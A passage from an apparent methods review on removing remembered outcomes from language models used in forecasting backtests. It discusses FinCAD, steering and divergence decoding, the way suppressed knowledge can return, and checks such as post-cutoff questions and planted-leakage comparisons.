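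Another concern is that the chosen values of $\alpha$ may have left most of Phi-4's memory of later years untouched. They averaged 0.68 in 2010–2012 but only 0.03 in 2019, although the model's training data ran to 2024. An automated search also selected a recall prompt for Phi-4 that tells the model to imagine a corporation whose financial stability is at risk. Subtracting the answer to that prompt could remove pessimism as well as memory.

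Li and colleagues also ranked 11 models by their Sharpe ratios when trading an S&P 500 fund. FinCAD raised the correlation between the 2010–2020 and 2025 rankings from 0.80 to 0.87, whereas masking names and strengthening the date instruction lowered it on average. But the improvement disappeared when they left out Qwen2.5-14B. They present their results as evidence about the whole system and say they can't attribute a particular gain or loss to memory.

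### Hidden knowledge and added caution

Suppressed knowledge can come back. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) notes that unlearning may change how a model retrieves knowledge without removing it, so a rephrased question can still elicit it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that models tend to recover forgotten content after further training on harmless data.

Hidden knowledge is a problem for a backtest only if it affects the forecasts, but an evaluator has to use more than one prompt to confirm that it doesn't.

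An intervention can also make a model more cautious. Suppose it moves every forecast halfway to 50%, so a 1% forecast based on memory becomes 25.5%. If the event didn't happen, the Brier score worsens from 0.0001 to 0.065. This looks like forgetting, even though the intervention treated remembered and reasoned forecasts the same way.

### Checks for an intervention

**Questions from after the cutoff** show how much an intervention changes forecasts that can't rely on recalled outcomes. Suppose it worsens the average Brier score by 0.08 on questions from before the cutoff and by 0.03 on those from after it. Only the difference of 0.05 is evidence of leakage, assuming the side effects are equal in both periods. Evaluators should compare individual forecasts as well as averages, because making an overconfident model more cautious can leave its average score unchanged or improve it. They should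 also apply the intervention at full strength to questions from after the cutoff, instead of letting it switch off automatically.

Suppressing memory should leave general ability unchanged, but damage can go undetected in exam scores. Merchant and Levy accepted only steering that kept two exam scores above 90% of their original level, but found that strong steering with one feature could insert Chinese characters into English words without affecting those scores. FinCAD lowered the average score across five tests by at most 1.7 percentage points for four of five models, but DeepSeek-7B lost 21.3 points on school mathematics. Evaluators should add questions about events shortly before the as-of date, because the model still needs to know about them.

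Planted leakage provides the most direct check, because the clean copy's forecast is the right answer for the leaky copy. An evaluator can apply the intervention to both copies of the model from an experiment like Zhang and Stadie's. Suppose the clean copy forecasts 40% and the leaky copy 10%. A good intervention moves the leaky copy to about 40% and leaves the clean copy where it is. If both end up at 50%, the intervention has only made the forecasts less confident.

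Merchant and Levy's 2026 tests of divergence decoding come closest to answering this question. They used TOFU, a benchmark of fictitious facts that includes a model trained without the facts to be forgotten. Across a broad range of settings, their method was statistically indistinguishable from that model on a measure of over- and under-forgetting. When they trained the large model to reproduce the adjusted output, it also revealed no more than that model under repeated questioning. But TOFU tests recall of facts, and a method that stops a model from stating a fact may still let that fact influence the probabilities it gives. No published study appears to have run the same test on forecasts.
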